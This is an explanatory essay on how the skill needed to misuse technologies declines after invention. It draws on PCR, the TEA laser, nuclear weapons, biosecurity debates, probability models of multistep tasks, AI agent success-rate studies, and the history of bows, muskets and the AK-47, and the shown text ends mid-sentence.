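# How the skill needed to misuse a technology declines after its invention

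## Inventing, making and misusing a technology take different skills

Most people who drive a car could neither design one nor build one from drawings. Karl Benz spent years on engine design before his petrol-driven car, patented in 1886, ran, whereas a driver today needs a course of lessons. Similarly, experts create many technologies that people with much less skill can use some years later, including people who mean harm. Security researchers call this fall in the skill needed *deskilling*. They disagree about how far it has gone in particular fields and how much it matters.

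The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a laboratory method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times, shows the pattern in more detail. DNA fingerprinting depends on it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis recalls that in the early years each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", who had the training and experience to get the reaction to work. Manufacturers later built the procedure into a machine. Users now need training on that machine, but they don't need to have studied under Kary Mullis, who invented PCR.

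### Four skills

A technology can require at least four kinds of skill: inventing it, reproducing it from a description, manufacturing it, and using a finished product. The TEA laser, a powerful gas laser, illustrates nearly all of them. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed its spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that the inventors succeeded by trial and error, despite written and verbal assurances that the principle could not work. Even afterwards they did not fully understand the laser, and one account of the work mentions four mutually contradictory theories of how it operated.

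The British laboratories seemed to have an easier task, since they knew the laser could be built and had articles, preprints and internal reports to work from. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from it. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Yet a person who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

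Seven laboratories are a small sample, and some of the difficulty came from rivalry. Scientists admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Still, the case shows quite clearly that reproducing a technology takes a different skill from inventing it, and that this skill depends heavily on whom one can ask.

Manufacturing adds the problem of making copies of reliable quality. In *What rough beast?*, Mukunda, Oye and Mohr (2009) retell an episode from the First World War, when France had lost factories to the German advance and sent the secret blueprints of its main field gun to American factories. The Americans could not make good enough guns until French workmen came and showed them how. Mukunda and colleagues add that a sophisticated automated factory today would need only an emailed design file. That may be true of a factory that already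 has the machines and the people to run them, but it doesn't show that anyone else could manage with only the file. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) describes a 2014 workshop at King's College London where a synthetic biologist made the point with aeroplanes, which consist of well-characterised parts but which hardly anyone in the street could build and fly.

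Physicists have also underestimated how hard it is to turn an idea into a working device. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied the history of nuclear weapons design, recounted in The Independent how Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. The Soviet Union obtained plans through espionage and, by Dennis's account, still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the original project. Much of that time went into building an industry, so it is a poor measure of skill alone.

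Using a finished product usually takes the least skill. Two Canadian firms bought rights to versions of the TEA laser, and one British laboratory bought a laser after failing to build one. But even a finished product takes some skill to use. Marris and colleagues note Collins's argument that even a bread machine with an instruction booklet takes some know-how that the booklet leaves out.

Misuse can require any of these skills. Someone who fires a bought gun or runs a malware kit (malicious software packaged for buyers who may not be able to write it) only needs to know how to use a finished product. If nobody sells the harmful thing, the person has to reproduce it from a description, and if the harm depends on quantity, they also have to manufacture it. Only someone who wants a means of harm that does not yet exist has to invent one.

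Many harmful projects are also chains of steps. Tucker (2011), in *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, stresses that a risk assessment has to consider the chance of getting every step right. A person therefore needs enough skill for the hardest step that they cannot buy or hire out. A new product that makes one step trivial may greatly reduce the skill needed, but only if no other step still takes an expert.

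### Required skill, deskilling and the skill gap

*Required skill* is the least skill a person needs to complete a stated task at a stated success rate, with the tools and help available at a given date. Without a success rate, one lucky beginner would count as proof that anybody can do the task. The date is needed because a claim about PCR could be true of the years when it took unusually skilled hands and false after the machine was introduced, or the reverse.

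*Deskilling* is a fall in the required skill that occurs when tools, products, instructions or services replace know-how. The *deskilling curve* plots the required skill for one task against the years since the technology was invented. If R(t) is the skill that a given misuse requires t years after the invention, deskilling between t₁ and a later date t₂ means R(t₂) < R(t₁). The *skill gap* at t is C − R(t), where C is the skill it took to create the technology. The subtraction assumes a common scale, such as years of training, and any such scale is rough.

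A wide gap between the skill needed to invent a technology and the skill needed to use it is not by itself evidence of deskilling. If a technology reaches the public as a finished product, the gap may be wide from the first day, and the skill needed to use it can then stay the same for decades. The skill needed does not have to fall over time. Researchers in Russia made certain measurements on sapphire crystals around 1980, but nobody in the West repeated them successfully until the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to know-how that had not been passed on. The skill needed can even rise if the people with the know-how retire before anyone learns it from them.

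### Price, permission and Braverman's deskilling

A falling price is different from deskilling, though people often treat them as the same. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), a journal article on common assumptions about bioterrorism, lists the assumption that biology is becoming easier separately from the assumption that made-to-order DNA is becoming cheaper. The TEA laser was hard to build even for laboratories that could afford it. Its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for items that any laser laboratory would already have owned, but laboratories with the money and the articles still could not make it work. Price does matter indirectly, because people with money can hire others who have the skill.

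Wider legal access to a technology doesn't necessarily lower the skill needed to use it. The Registry of Standard Biological Parts, a collection of DNA components for engineers to combine, was open to interested researchers without patents or other restrictions, yet Tucker reports that many of the student teams working with such parts had trouble getting them to behave reliably. They had permission and materials but lacked know-how. A ban can still raise the required skill, which is defined relative to the tools available at a given date. If the ban takes a finished product off the market, a person who could once have bought it now has to make it.

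"Deskilling" also has an older meaning. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman described how managers broke craft work into simple, closely supervised tasks, so that workers lost both their skills and their control over the job. In the security sense, deskilling is a fall in the skill a task requires of anyone who attempts it. A single change can have both effects, but it need not. Machines in a mill, for example, may leave weavers with less skill without making it easier for someone who has no mill to make cloth.

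This ambiguity has caused confusion. At the King's College workshop, security specialists took deskilling to mean that anyone would soon be able to engineer organisms. One synthetic biologist replied that the term referred to something like the Industrial Revolution, when work moved from a few skilled craftsmen to a systematic process that still required plenty of skill. The organisers' workshop report, by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), also titled *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, sets out both readings. Under the industrial reading, some parts of production depend less on craft skill, but the work as a whole still takes specialised teams and complicated machinery. Evidence for that kind of change is therefore weak evidence that a lone outsider could manage the whole task.

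### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Most arguments about deskilling depend on a distinction between explicit and tacit technical knowledge. Explicit knowledge, as Tucker defines it, is information that people can write down, as in a recipe or a laboratory protocol, and pass on impersonally. Tacit knowledge consists of skills, know-how and sensory cues that people acquire through practice and cannot write down. The idea comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

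Some tacit knowledge could be written down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly, and that perhaps nobody can. In later work, which Jefferson and colleagues summarise, Collins calls knowledge "weak" tacit knowledge if people could write it down but have not, through inability, unwillingness or impracticality. For example, one British laboratory trying to build a laser received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and found the job impossible. Two other laboratories built working lasers with less exact methods. One, also British, filed the electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and the other, in America, used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Anyone who knew that a rough shape was enough could easily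 have written it down.

Tucker further divides tacit knowledge into personal and communal kinds. Personal knowledge belongs to an individual, who gets it from a master or by long trial and error, and it tends to decay without regular practice. Communal knowledge belongs to a team of specialists whose separate skills fit together, and moving it means rebuilding a set of practices in a new place. Dennis gives an example from within the United States. When a second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. They were also attempting novel designs, so missing tacit knowledge was probably only part of the reason.

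A lack of tacit knowledge may stop a small group from building a weapon but only delay a state. Dennis thinks it is unlikely to stop a state's programme, though he expects more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. A state can bear these setbacks. Tucker points out that mastering a difficult technique takes repeated attempts, which require ample time and a stable place to work, and that people in hiding seldom have these.

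### How know-how gets replaced

Know-how can give way to something else by several routes, and most technologies have used more than one.

- Written instruction, in the broad sense that includes drawings and film. The *Journal of Visualized Experiments* has published video of laboratory techniques since 2006, to catch details that text misses.
- Standard parts, which let a builder combine components that someone else has already designed and tested.
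- Kits, which package the materials for one procedure. Tucker warns that they do not always remove the need for tacit knowledge when a scientist applies them to a particular experiment.
- Finished products, such as the PCR machine.
- Hired services. Schmidt (2008), in *Diffusion of synthetic biology*, observed that reading and synthesising DNA had once taken scientists with doctorates, and that technical assistants now did it, or laboratories sent the work out to automated machines.
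- Interactive advice, where the learner can ask. One American university laboratory had an unusually detailed article on building a TEA laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Its staff began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were really correct, and changed their plans after the call.

Instruction and advice make a person more able, while products and services make the task easier. The task stays easier only while someone keeps supplying those products and services, whereas published instructions are hard to withdraw. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, though only partly. AI models extend the last route on the list because they answer follow-up questions at any hour. Researchers now run trials of their *uplift*, the improvement in a person's performance from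 access to an AI model, compared with a control group that usually has only the internet. Many of these trials recruit *novices*, people with little or no training in the field, as each study defines it.

### How the idea entered security writing

People worried about de-skilling in biology before they called it that. By 2003 Rob Carlson, an early promoter of synthetic biology, had written in a biosecurity journal that the proliferation of skills was inevitable. In 2006 Christopher Chyba of Princeton argued in *Arms Control Today* that automation and commercial supply would let people with only basic scientific skills make whole genomes. In March 2008 Tucker warned that the pool of people with relevant know-how was expanding rapidly, and drew a comparison with the hackers who write computer viruses. A few months later Schmidt wrote about synthetic biology's "de-skilling" agenda, mainly as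 a problem of laboratory safety.

Mukunda and colleagues gave the fullest early account of the idea in 2009. They described a "skill gradient" between elite practitioners and non-experts, and argued that deskilling and modular design could flatten it, so that less skilled people could repeat what the best laboratories had done. The gradient compares two groups of people at one date, whereas the skill gap compares two tasks, creating and misusing, that may be decades apart. A technology can have both a steep gradient and a wide gap if experts can do far more with it than novices but novices can still do some harm.

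Mukunda and colleagues drew their evidence largely from interviews. Every synthetic biologist among the first eight interviewees named deskilling as one of the field's most important aspects. But these biologists' stated aim was to bring deskilling about, and Marris and colleagues later objected that the security literature had adopted the promoters' own account of their field. Mukunda and colleagues were more cautious than some who cited them. They conceded that ordinary progress in biotechnology had so far largely failed to replace the tacit knowledge that weapons work needs.

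Similar promises have failed before. Tucker cites the historian Helen Anne Curry, who found that American agricultural interests between 1925 and 1955 promised amateur gardeners new plant varieties through radium, X-rays and chemicals. New roses and orchids did appear, but the methods never became an amateur pastime. Tucker concluded in 2011 that deskilling proceeds unevenly, and that researchers should stop trading anecdotes and find out why some techniques become easy and others don't.

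## How the required skill is measured

To show that the required skill has fallen, researchers have to measure it at two dates. They cannot measure it directly, so they use proxies, mainly training time, schooling, team size, time to completion and the success rate of novices. Each of these can change for reasons unrelated to the required skill.

### Five yardsticks

Training time measures required skill best when people learn a task mainly through a course, as with driving. It is less reliable for tasks that depend on specific experience, such as building a TEA laser, where having built one before mattered more than years of experience in physics. Institutions also set course lengths for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. For example, a government might double the compulsory hours of driving lessons even though cars have not become harder to drive.

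Skill can also be measured by schooling, which is easier to look up. *The Accelerating Pace of the Democratization of Biotechnology* (Jackson, Sumner and colleagues, 2019) uses it to rate laboratory techniques on four levels. A technique needs "low" skill if secondary-school biology is enough, "medium" if it takes a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, "high" if it takes postgraduate or industrial experience, and "very high" if it probably takes several people with such experience. The scale is coarse, because two people with the same degree may have spent very different amounts of time in a laboratory, and a technique can become much easier without moving to a lower level.

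Team size and time to completion both depend on the amount of work as well as the skill required. Los Alamos needed thousands of staff partly because the bomb took many specialties and partly because there was so much to do. A long task can be easy, and a novice may still succeed at an expert's one-hour job by spending a weekend on it.

The success rate of novices is the measure closest to the definition of required skill, because an experimenter can fix the task, the tools and the date, and then count how many people succeed. But it covers only one level of skill. If 10% of novices succeed, the rate doesn't show whether the other 90% need another week of practice or another three years. Volunteers in a trial may also care less about the result than someone with a motive, though they usually get a safe, equipped place to work. And when few people succeed, a small trial may not detect a difference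 between two groups' success rates.

The evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, combines five factors into one score for an attack: the time, expertise, inside knowledge of the product, opportunity for access, and equipment it needs. The levels of expertise are "layman", "proficient", "expert" and "multiple experts". Evaluators may use the top level only when separate steps need experts in strictly different fields. Otherwise they score the highest expertise that any part of the attack needs.

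The manual also notes that these factors can partly replace each other, since better equipment or more expertise can save time. This makes the total score hard to interpret as a measure of skill. According to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, expertise adds between 0 and 8 points, while time adds between 1 point for less than a week and 19 for more than six months. A faster computer could therefore lower the total considerably without changing the expertise needed. Common Criteria acknowledges that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

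GlobalPlatform shows that smartcard evaluators score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it. This distinction is similar to the one between inventing a technology and using it. The Common Criteria manual assumes that whoever identifies an attack also writes a step-by-step script, which can then be used against another copy of the same product.

### The required skill depends on the chosen success rate

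Let p(s, t) be the chance that a person of skill s succeeds at a stated task at date t, which normally rises with s. The required skill R(t) is the lowest s for which p(s, t) ≥ q, where q is a chosen success rate. Different choices of q give different deskilling curves for the same task, and these curves may fall at different times or rates.

Suppose we measure skill as years of training, s, and the probability of success, p, follows an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−(s − m)/w)). The parameter m is the training at which half of people succeed, and w is how gradually success rises with training. Suppose also that a new tool lowers m from 6 years to 5 and raises w from 1.5 to 2. These invented numbers give the following required skill.

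| Chosen success rate | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 years | 0.6 years |
| 50% | 6.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 90% | 9.3 years | 9.4 years |

If a tool helps beginners succeed occasionally but does little to make them reliable, the measured drop in required skill depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Analysts could correctly report a large drop at a 10% threshold and none at 90%.

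The most useful success rate depends on who might try and how many. Someone with one chance and a lot to lose needs a high success rate. But if a thousand people each try once, a 1% rate produces about ten successes, so the low-rate curve matters more when very many people might try.

The choice of success rate can matter a lot in tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) estimated the length of task that agents complete at a given success rate, with length measured by the time a human needs. The tasks that agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. Both lengths doubled about every seven months, so the choice of rate affected the estimated length much more than how fast it grew. The study had too little data to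 estimate lengths with confidence at rates such as 95%.

### Tasks with several steps

If every step of a task has to succeed and the steps are independent, a person's chance of completing the task is the product of the chances at each step:

p(s, t) = p₁(s, t) × p₂(s, t) × … × pₙ(s, t)

A person with a 50% chance of completing each of five steps completes all five 3.1% of the time. If a new product makes one step certain, that rate doubles to 6.3%. If required skill is defined as the level that gives a 50% success rate overall, this person is still far below it. Raising the chance of completing each step to 80% gives an overall success rate of 33%.

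When some steps in a process are harder than others, the effect of a product depends on which step it replaces. If four steps each have a 95% chance of success and a fifth has a 5% chance, the whole process succeeds about 4.1% of the time. Making one of the easy steps certain raises this to only 4.3%, whereas raising the hard step to 95% gives 77%. A kit that replaces an easy step may therefore sell well and save experts many hours while barely reducing the skill required.

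Repeated attempts can raise the success rate as much as better tools can. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance of success and a person can try each one up to three times, they have an 87.5% chance of completing a given step and a 51% chance of completing all five. This works only if the person can tell that a step has failed and is able to try again. Tucker pointed out that people in hiding often can't. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts and the time allowed.

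Correlation between steps also changes the result. Suppose that half of a group has a 90% chance of passing each step and the other half has a 10% chance. The average at the first step is still 50%, but about 30% of the group completes all five steps, compared with 3.1% if the steps were independent. People who pass the early steps are mostly the able ones, and they tend to pass the later steps too. Making one step certain raises that share only from about 30% to 33%. A crude measure such as schooling creates this kind of correlation because it puts people of very different ability on the same level. A shared cause, such as one faulty piece of equipment used throughout, has a similar effect.

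There is little direct data on how success falls as chains lengthen, and much of it comes from AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Success would then fall exponentially with task length, much as it does in a chain of equal, independent steps. The model predicts that tasks completed 80% of the time are about a third as long as those completed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found a larger difference between the two lengths, which fits better with a risk that declines as the work goes on.

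*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since changed his view for this reason. One later analysis found a stronger version of the same pattern in humans. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cautions that such data can't distinguish a risk that really declines within each task from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The mixture alone would make the risk appear to decline, just as a mixture of able and less able people does in the example above.

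*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers some support for the multiplication rule. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task, the best-fitting curve was one in which each added step multiplies the success rate by the same factor. In the other eight, the success rate stayed roughly steady until the task reached a critical length, then dropped. The rule is therefore a reasonable first approximation for software agents, but it may not be for people working with their hands.

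### How many people a lower requirement lets in

A fall in the required skill matters partly because more people then meet the requirement. How many more depends on how skill is spread across the population. If skill followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 32 people in a million would be more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 1,350 would be more than 3 above, and about 22,750 would be more than 2 above. Lowering the requirement from 4 to 3 standard deviations would multiply the number who qualify by about 43, adding about 1,300 people per million. Lowering it from 3 to 2 would multiply the number by only about 17 but add about 21,400 people per million.

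The assumption that skill follows a bell curve is doubtful for specialised work. Most people have never tried to do laboratory work or write software, while a small trained group is good at it, so skill probably clusters around a few professions. The required skill could fall a long way through the gap between trained people and everyone else before many more people qualified, and a slight further fall could then qualify a great many. Researchers also know least about the extreme end of the distribution, where the multipliers are largest. Nor would everyone with enough skill necessarily try to misuse the technology.

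*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) combines the number of people and the number of steps in one model. In the model, an actor must complete N independent steps to carry out a biological attack. The actor's chance of success at each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's "power", which reflects both resources and ability. Power is assumed to follow a power-law distribution, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones.

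Weak actors are more numerous, but strong actors are more likely to succeed at each step. The strong actors' advantage grows with every added step because the chances multiply. As a simplified example, suppose that 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step, one strong actor has a 90% chance, and all of them try once.

| Steps | Expected successes among 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes for one strong actor |
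|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

A successful attack almost certainly comes from the strong actor if it takes five steps, and from a weak one if it takes two. Sandberg and Nelson find the same pattern in their fuller model, where the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds.

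This makes products that remove whole steps more worrying than products that make steps a little easier. But the model uses assumed distributions, and it concerns who would be responsible if an attack occurred, not how likely an attack is. Weak actors would also do better if ability at one step were correlated with ability at the others, because some of them would be good at every step.

### What the record of misuse leaves out

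Records of past misuse omit much of the information needed to estimate p(s, t). Suppose that ten people of similar skill try something and one succeeds, so that p is 10%. If the nine failures leave no trace, such people appear to succeed every time, and the required skill looks lower than it is. Some successes also go undetected, and because skilled people are probably better at hiding what they did, less skilled people may be overrepresented in the known cases. An absence of recorded cases may mean that the task is too hard or that nobody wanted to do it.

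Records that leave out failed attempts can also make the people who try look more skilled than they are. Benmelech and Berrebi (2007), in *Attack Assignments in Terror Organizations and The Productivity of Suicide Bombers*, studied 148 Palestinian suicide bombers from 2000 to 2005. Of the 42 who failed or were stopped, 7% had gone beyond high school, compared with 23% of the rest. The share for the whole sample was 18%, whereas Berrebi had found 55% in an earlier study that left out failed attackers.

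The two economists suggest that leaving out failures had biased the earlier figure upwards. It probably had, but this can't explain most of the difference, because dropping the failures from their own sample raises the share only from 18% to 23%. They also point out that the earlier study covered different years, when the groups may have been choosier about recruits. That study could also count only bombers whose education Berrebi could trace.

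The same data show why the average skill of known attackers can be higher than the minimum an attack requires. The bombers were better educated than the comparable Palestinian population, of whom 8% had gone beyond high school. Benmelech and Berrebi argue that groups prefer more able recruits and send them to more important targets. Yet 77% of the bombers who did not fail had no education beyond high school, so the groups didn't need recruits who had it. A similar gap can arise with individuals, because a highly skilled person may choose a simple method that a beginner could have used.

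### Curves drawn from judgement

Most published deskilling curves come from expert judgement, since few people have counted successes and failures at different levels of skill. The best-known chart in computer security, which shows the knowledge attackers need falling over time, is a judgement by the American response centre CERT. In biology, the early forecasts by Carlson, Schmidt and Tucker were also judgements. Jefferson and colleagues note that one of Tucker's articles had 96 citations by July 2014. Repetition made the forecast familiar but added no measurements.

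Jackson and colleagues at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific took a more systematic approach. They traced 22 biological techniques introduced between 1937 and 2012, and noted when each reached milestones such as the first sale of equipment or the first use in university teaching. Other researchers had repeated more than three-quarters of the techniques within a year. The median technique came within reach of people with little skill and little money after 12 to 13 years, and companies offered it as a paid service after 16 years. From the trend, they predicted that a technique new in 2020 would reach such people in less than 4.5 years, and one new in 2030 in less than 3.5.

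The dates of sales and courses are documented, but the skill ratings are the authors' judgments. They treated teaching in schools and universities as a sign that people with few resources could use a technique, although a class has a teacher and prepared materials. They also generally assumed that a paid service made a technique available to unskilled buyers. This fits the definition of required skill, which includes available help, but it applies to misuse only if the company would accept the order. *Democratizing biotechnology requires more than availability* (2021) was a letter responding to the study in Nature Biotechnology, the journal that had published it.

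The predicted acceleration is weaker evidence than the medians. Jackson and colleagues chose techniques that had become widespread, and they acknowledge that the only recent ones they could include were those that had spread fast. A technique from 2012 that needed 15 years to become easy could not have done so by 2019, while one from 1950 had plenty of time. This cut-off would make recent techniques seem to become easy faster even if nothing had changed. Jackson and colleagues consider the problem minor because the trend runs through the whole period. That is a fair defence of the trend among older techniques, but the forecasts for 2020 and 2030 extend the line from its recent end, where the cut-off distorts it most. The medians are also limited because they describe only techniques that spread, and a technique that stayed difficult had little chance of entering the sample.

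## Firearms and the training their users need

The most familiar example of deskilling is the replacement of bows by guns. On the common account, European armies gave up the bow because they could train a gunner in days rather than the years an archer took. In a well-known version from the 1970s, *The Weapons of Sixteenth Century Warfare at Sea*, John Guilmartin, a historian of galley warfare, wrote that a few days and a good drill sergeant might produce a reasonably good arquebusier, a soldier with an early shoulder gun. A competent archer needed many years and "a whole way of life".

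Guilmartin made this comparison about the Turkish composite bow, which steppe horsemen learned to shoot as children while they guarded their herds, though people often repeat it about the English longbow. He thought the composite bow was the better weapon for most purposes in the hands of a strong, experienced archer. Such an archer could hit a target the size of a mounted man at 280 yards about one time in four, whereas hitting a man with a musket at 80 yards was exceptional. Guilmartin thought the gun's advantage was that armies could replace the people who used it. Spain could use American silver to raise musketeers almost at will. The Ottomans needed many years to raise a force of archers, and Guilmartin saw signs that they never quite recovered from their losses at the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571.

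Much of the fall in training time seems to have come before guns, with the crossbow, which an ordinary person could learn to draw and aim in a few hours. The medieval Church banned its use against Christians, and Guilmartin thinks it did so because almost anyone could kill an armoured knight with one. The arquebus later replaced the crossbow among largely the same users, such as sailors and town militias.

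### The dispute over training

*Musketeers Were Not Easier to Train than Archers*, an article on the website Bow vs. Musket, disputes the common view that they were. Its author looked for every English commentary on the two weapons published in the sixteenth century, and reports that neither side listed quick or cheap training among the gun's advantages. They argued about range, accuracy and killing power instead. Sir Roger Williams, a veteran of the wars in the Low Countries, wrote in 1590 that he would rather have 500 musketeers than 1,500 archers. In Robert Barret's 1598 dialogue on modern warfare, a captain says that 600 good musketeers would drive 1,000 bowmen from their ground. He also warns that firearms in unskilled hands may do their users "more hurt then good", so soldiers must practise often.

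Some modern historians also dispute the claim that guns needed little training. In *The Elizabethan Militia* (1967), Lindsay Boynton called it "specious" because military training was becoming more thorough just as guns took over. In *The Military Revolutions in Sixteenth-Century Europe* (1995), Eltis argued that arquebusiers and musketeers needed considerable training to fight effectively, and that even writers who doubted the gun's superiority thought it needed experienced users.

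Bow vs. Musket is openly partisan. Its page on Humfrey Barwick, a soldier who wrote in favour of the gun, accuses the historian Thomas Esper of lying about what Barwick claimed. The silence it found in the sources is evidence, but England's existing training of archers could also explain it. A law of Henry VIII required parents to give every boy from 7 to 17 a bow and two arrows. Bishop Hugh Latimer recalled that his bows got bigger as he grew. A captain at the siege of Rouen in 1593 suggested arming labourers with pikes and bows because these weapons needed no teaching, but most of these men had handled a bow since childhood.

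The government also didn't pay for that practice. Sir John Smythe, who wanted to keep the longbow, praised archery for costing the king and the realm nothing, and the state could collect fines from men who neglected it. Gunners needed wages, instructors and powder. A plan of 1567 to train 4,000 of them would have cost £16,656 a year, or about £4 3s. for each man, which was some 125 days' pay at the ordinary wage of eight pence a day. An official could therefore reasonably think the gun took more training, even if an archer had spent far more hours learning. The site's author now says that the article should have been called "Musketeers were not cheaper to train than archers", and concedes that muskets are far easier to aim.

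### Killing power can replace skill

Many who reject the training explanation say guns replaced bows because they were more lethal. The historian Bret Devereaux takes this view in ACOUP's *Collections* (2025). He estimates that an arrow shot at well-equipped ancient infantry had a 0.5% to 1% chance of killing or disabling anyone. The strongest war bows delivered about 130 joules on impact, while early muskets delivered 1,000 to 2,000 joules, enough to pierce most armour.

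A more lethal weapon lowers the skill needed to disable an armoured opponent at a given success rate, even if it is no easier to aim. A bow's power comes from the archer's body. War bows took between 80 and 170 pounds of force to draw, against 40 to 60 for most modern hunting bows, and Williams complained that archers lost the strength to draw theirs after a few months in the field. A musket's power comes from gunpowder, so a weak shooter's bullet hits as hard as a strong one's. The heaviest guns still required strength to use. Guilmartin thought that only large and powerful men could fire the Spanish musket, which weighed at least 18 pounds.

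### Marksmanship and drill

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of training as one. A soldier had to learn to load and aim a gun, and also to do so in formation. A good soldier took 20 to 30 seconds to reload a matchlock, a gun fired by a smouldering cord, so ranks of musketeers took turns to fire and then withdrew to reload. Everyone had to keep his place while carrying a lit cord near other men's gunpowder. Bow vs. Musket describes a skirmish at the siege of Leith in which an untrained man reached for powder while holding his burning cord, and the explosion killed and injured more men than the fighting did.

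Armies worked hard to teach these movements. In 1607 the Dutch published an illustrated manual with 42 numbered positions for each type of firearm (Parker, 1976, *The "Military Revolution," 1560-1660*). In China, a Ming officer who fought pirates recorded a song about reloading, which Inkstick's *Drilling Down Part I* cites as evidence of volley drill. The historian Michael Roberts, whose theory Parker was testing, had argued that the new formations no longer needed exceptionally skilled individuals but did need men who moved in unison. An army could therefore recruit less able men and still spend more on training them.

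The figures for training time cover such different things that they hardly conflict.

| Who was trained | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbowman | A few hours | Drawing and aiming (Guilmartin's estimate) |
| Arquebusier | A few days | Becoming "reasonably good" (Guilmartin's estimate) |
| English militia, from 1573 | Nominally 30 days a year | Periodic training under experienced soldiers |
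| Spanish recruit | One or two years | Arms drill and discipline in a garrison before active service (Parker) |
| Composite-bow archer | Many years | Becoming competent (Guilmartin's estimate) |

Bow vs. Musket reports, second-hand, Barwick's claim that pikemen would be better trained in six days than a musketeer in sixty. This supports Boynton and Eltis, but it compares the musket with the pike, so it doesn't show whether the musket was easier to learn than the bow. It fits Parker's view that the pike, more than the gun, first opened armies to unlimited numbers of ordinary men. A pikeman's basic equipment cost little more than a week of his wages.

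The shorter training figures are more relevant to misuse, because a lone attacker did not have to keep formation or face an enemy line. Boynton and Eltis may be right about armies, but that would not show that one person needed long training to hurt someone with a gun. The attacker still had to load the weapon safely, which took skill with a matchlock.

### Why only England adopted the longbow

England relied on the longbow for more than a century, although it took more training than the crossbow, which France and Scotland kept despite repeated defeats. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, attribute this difference to politics. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of people to use it, so a rebellious noble could raise an army from them. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was stable enough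 for its rulers to take this risk.

Readers of Schneier on Security, a blog that discussed the paper in 2016, objected that England was not very stable, citing the peasants' revolt of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the throne and the Wars of the Roses. Allen and Leeson need only show that France and Scotland were less stable, and they compare political stability, wealth and the choice of weapon across countries and over time. But because only England adopted the longbow, it is hard to separate the effect of stability from that of other conditions particular to England. France also kept a militia of archers until 1535. It may have ended partly because nobles disliked arming commoners, which would fit the theory, but its existence shows that French kings sometimes took the risk.

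In Guilmartin's account, elites feared the crossbow because anyone could use it, while in Allen and Leeson's, rulers feared the longbow, which took years to master. Both fears make sense if making a weapon and using it are separate barriers. The crossbow was easy to use but harder to make, so a ruler might be able to control the supply. Almost any village could make longbows, so the main barrier was the archer's skill. England itself removed that barrier by making everyone practise. The weapons a country adopts are therefore poor evidence of how much skill each one required.

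### Factories took over part of the skill

Guns were easier to make and use than composite bows. A composite bow took years to build, and its maker learned the craft under a master. Guilmartin writes that workshops could produce firearms by methods close to mass production, and that unskilled workers could make the bullets. In 1599, the Dutch secured the money to equip their whole field army with weapons of the same size and calibre.

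Factories later supplied ready-made cartridges, so soldiers no longer had to handle powder and bullet separately, and repeating weapons reloaded themselves. Most of the movements in the 1607 manual became unnecessary, as did the burning cord that had made mistakes so dangerous. Guilmartin observes that designers now try to make weapons foolproof, so that results differ little from one user to another.

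### The Kalashnikov

The best-known product of this approach is the Soviet AK-47 rifle, which Mikhail Kalashnikov designed in the 1940s. *Power to the People* (2020), by Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism and technology, uses the AK-47 and dynamite as its two historical cases. T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, summarises the book in his review *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (2020). The rifle was light, simple and extremely reliable. It gave small groups of insurgents firepower at least equal to that of government troops in close fights, which was a large advantage because the insurgents usually chose when to attack.

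The rifle's wide spread depended on mass production as well as good design. Factories across the Warsaw Pact countries, and in Egypt and China, made so many that tens of thousands reached legal and illegal markets. Hammes concludes that diffusion was as critical as invention.

Cronin's broader theory is that violent groups outside the state seldom use the most advanced technology. They take what is already widespread and find unexpected uses for it. In her account they look for weapons that are

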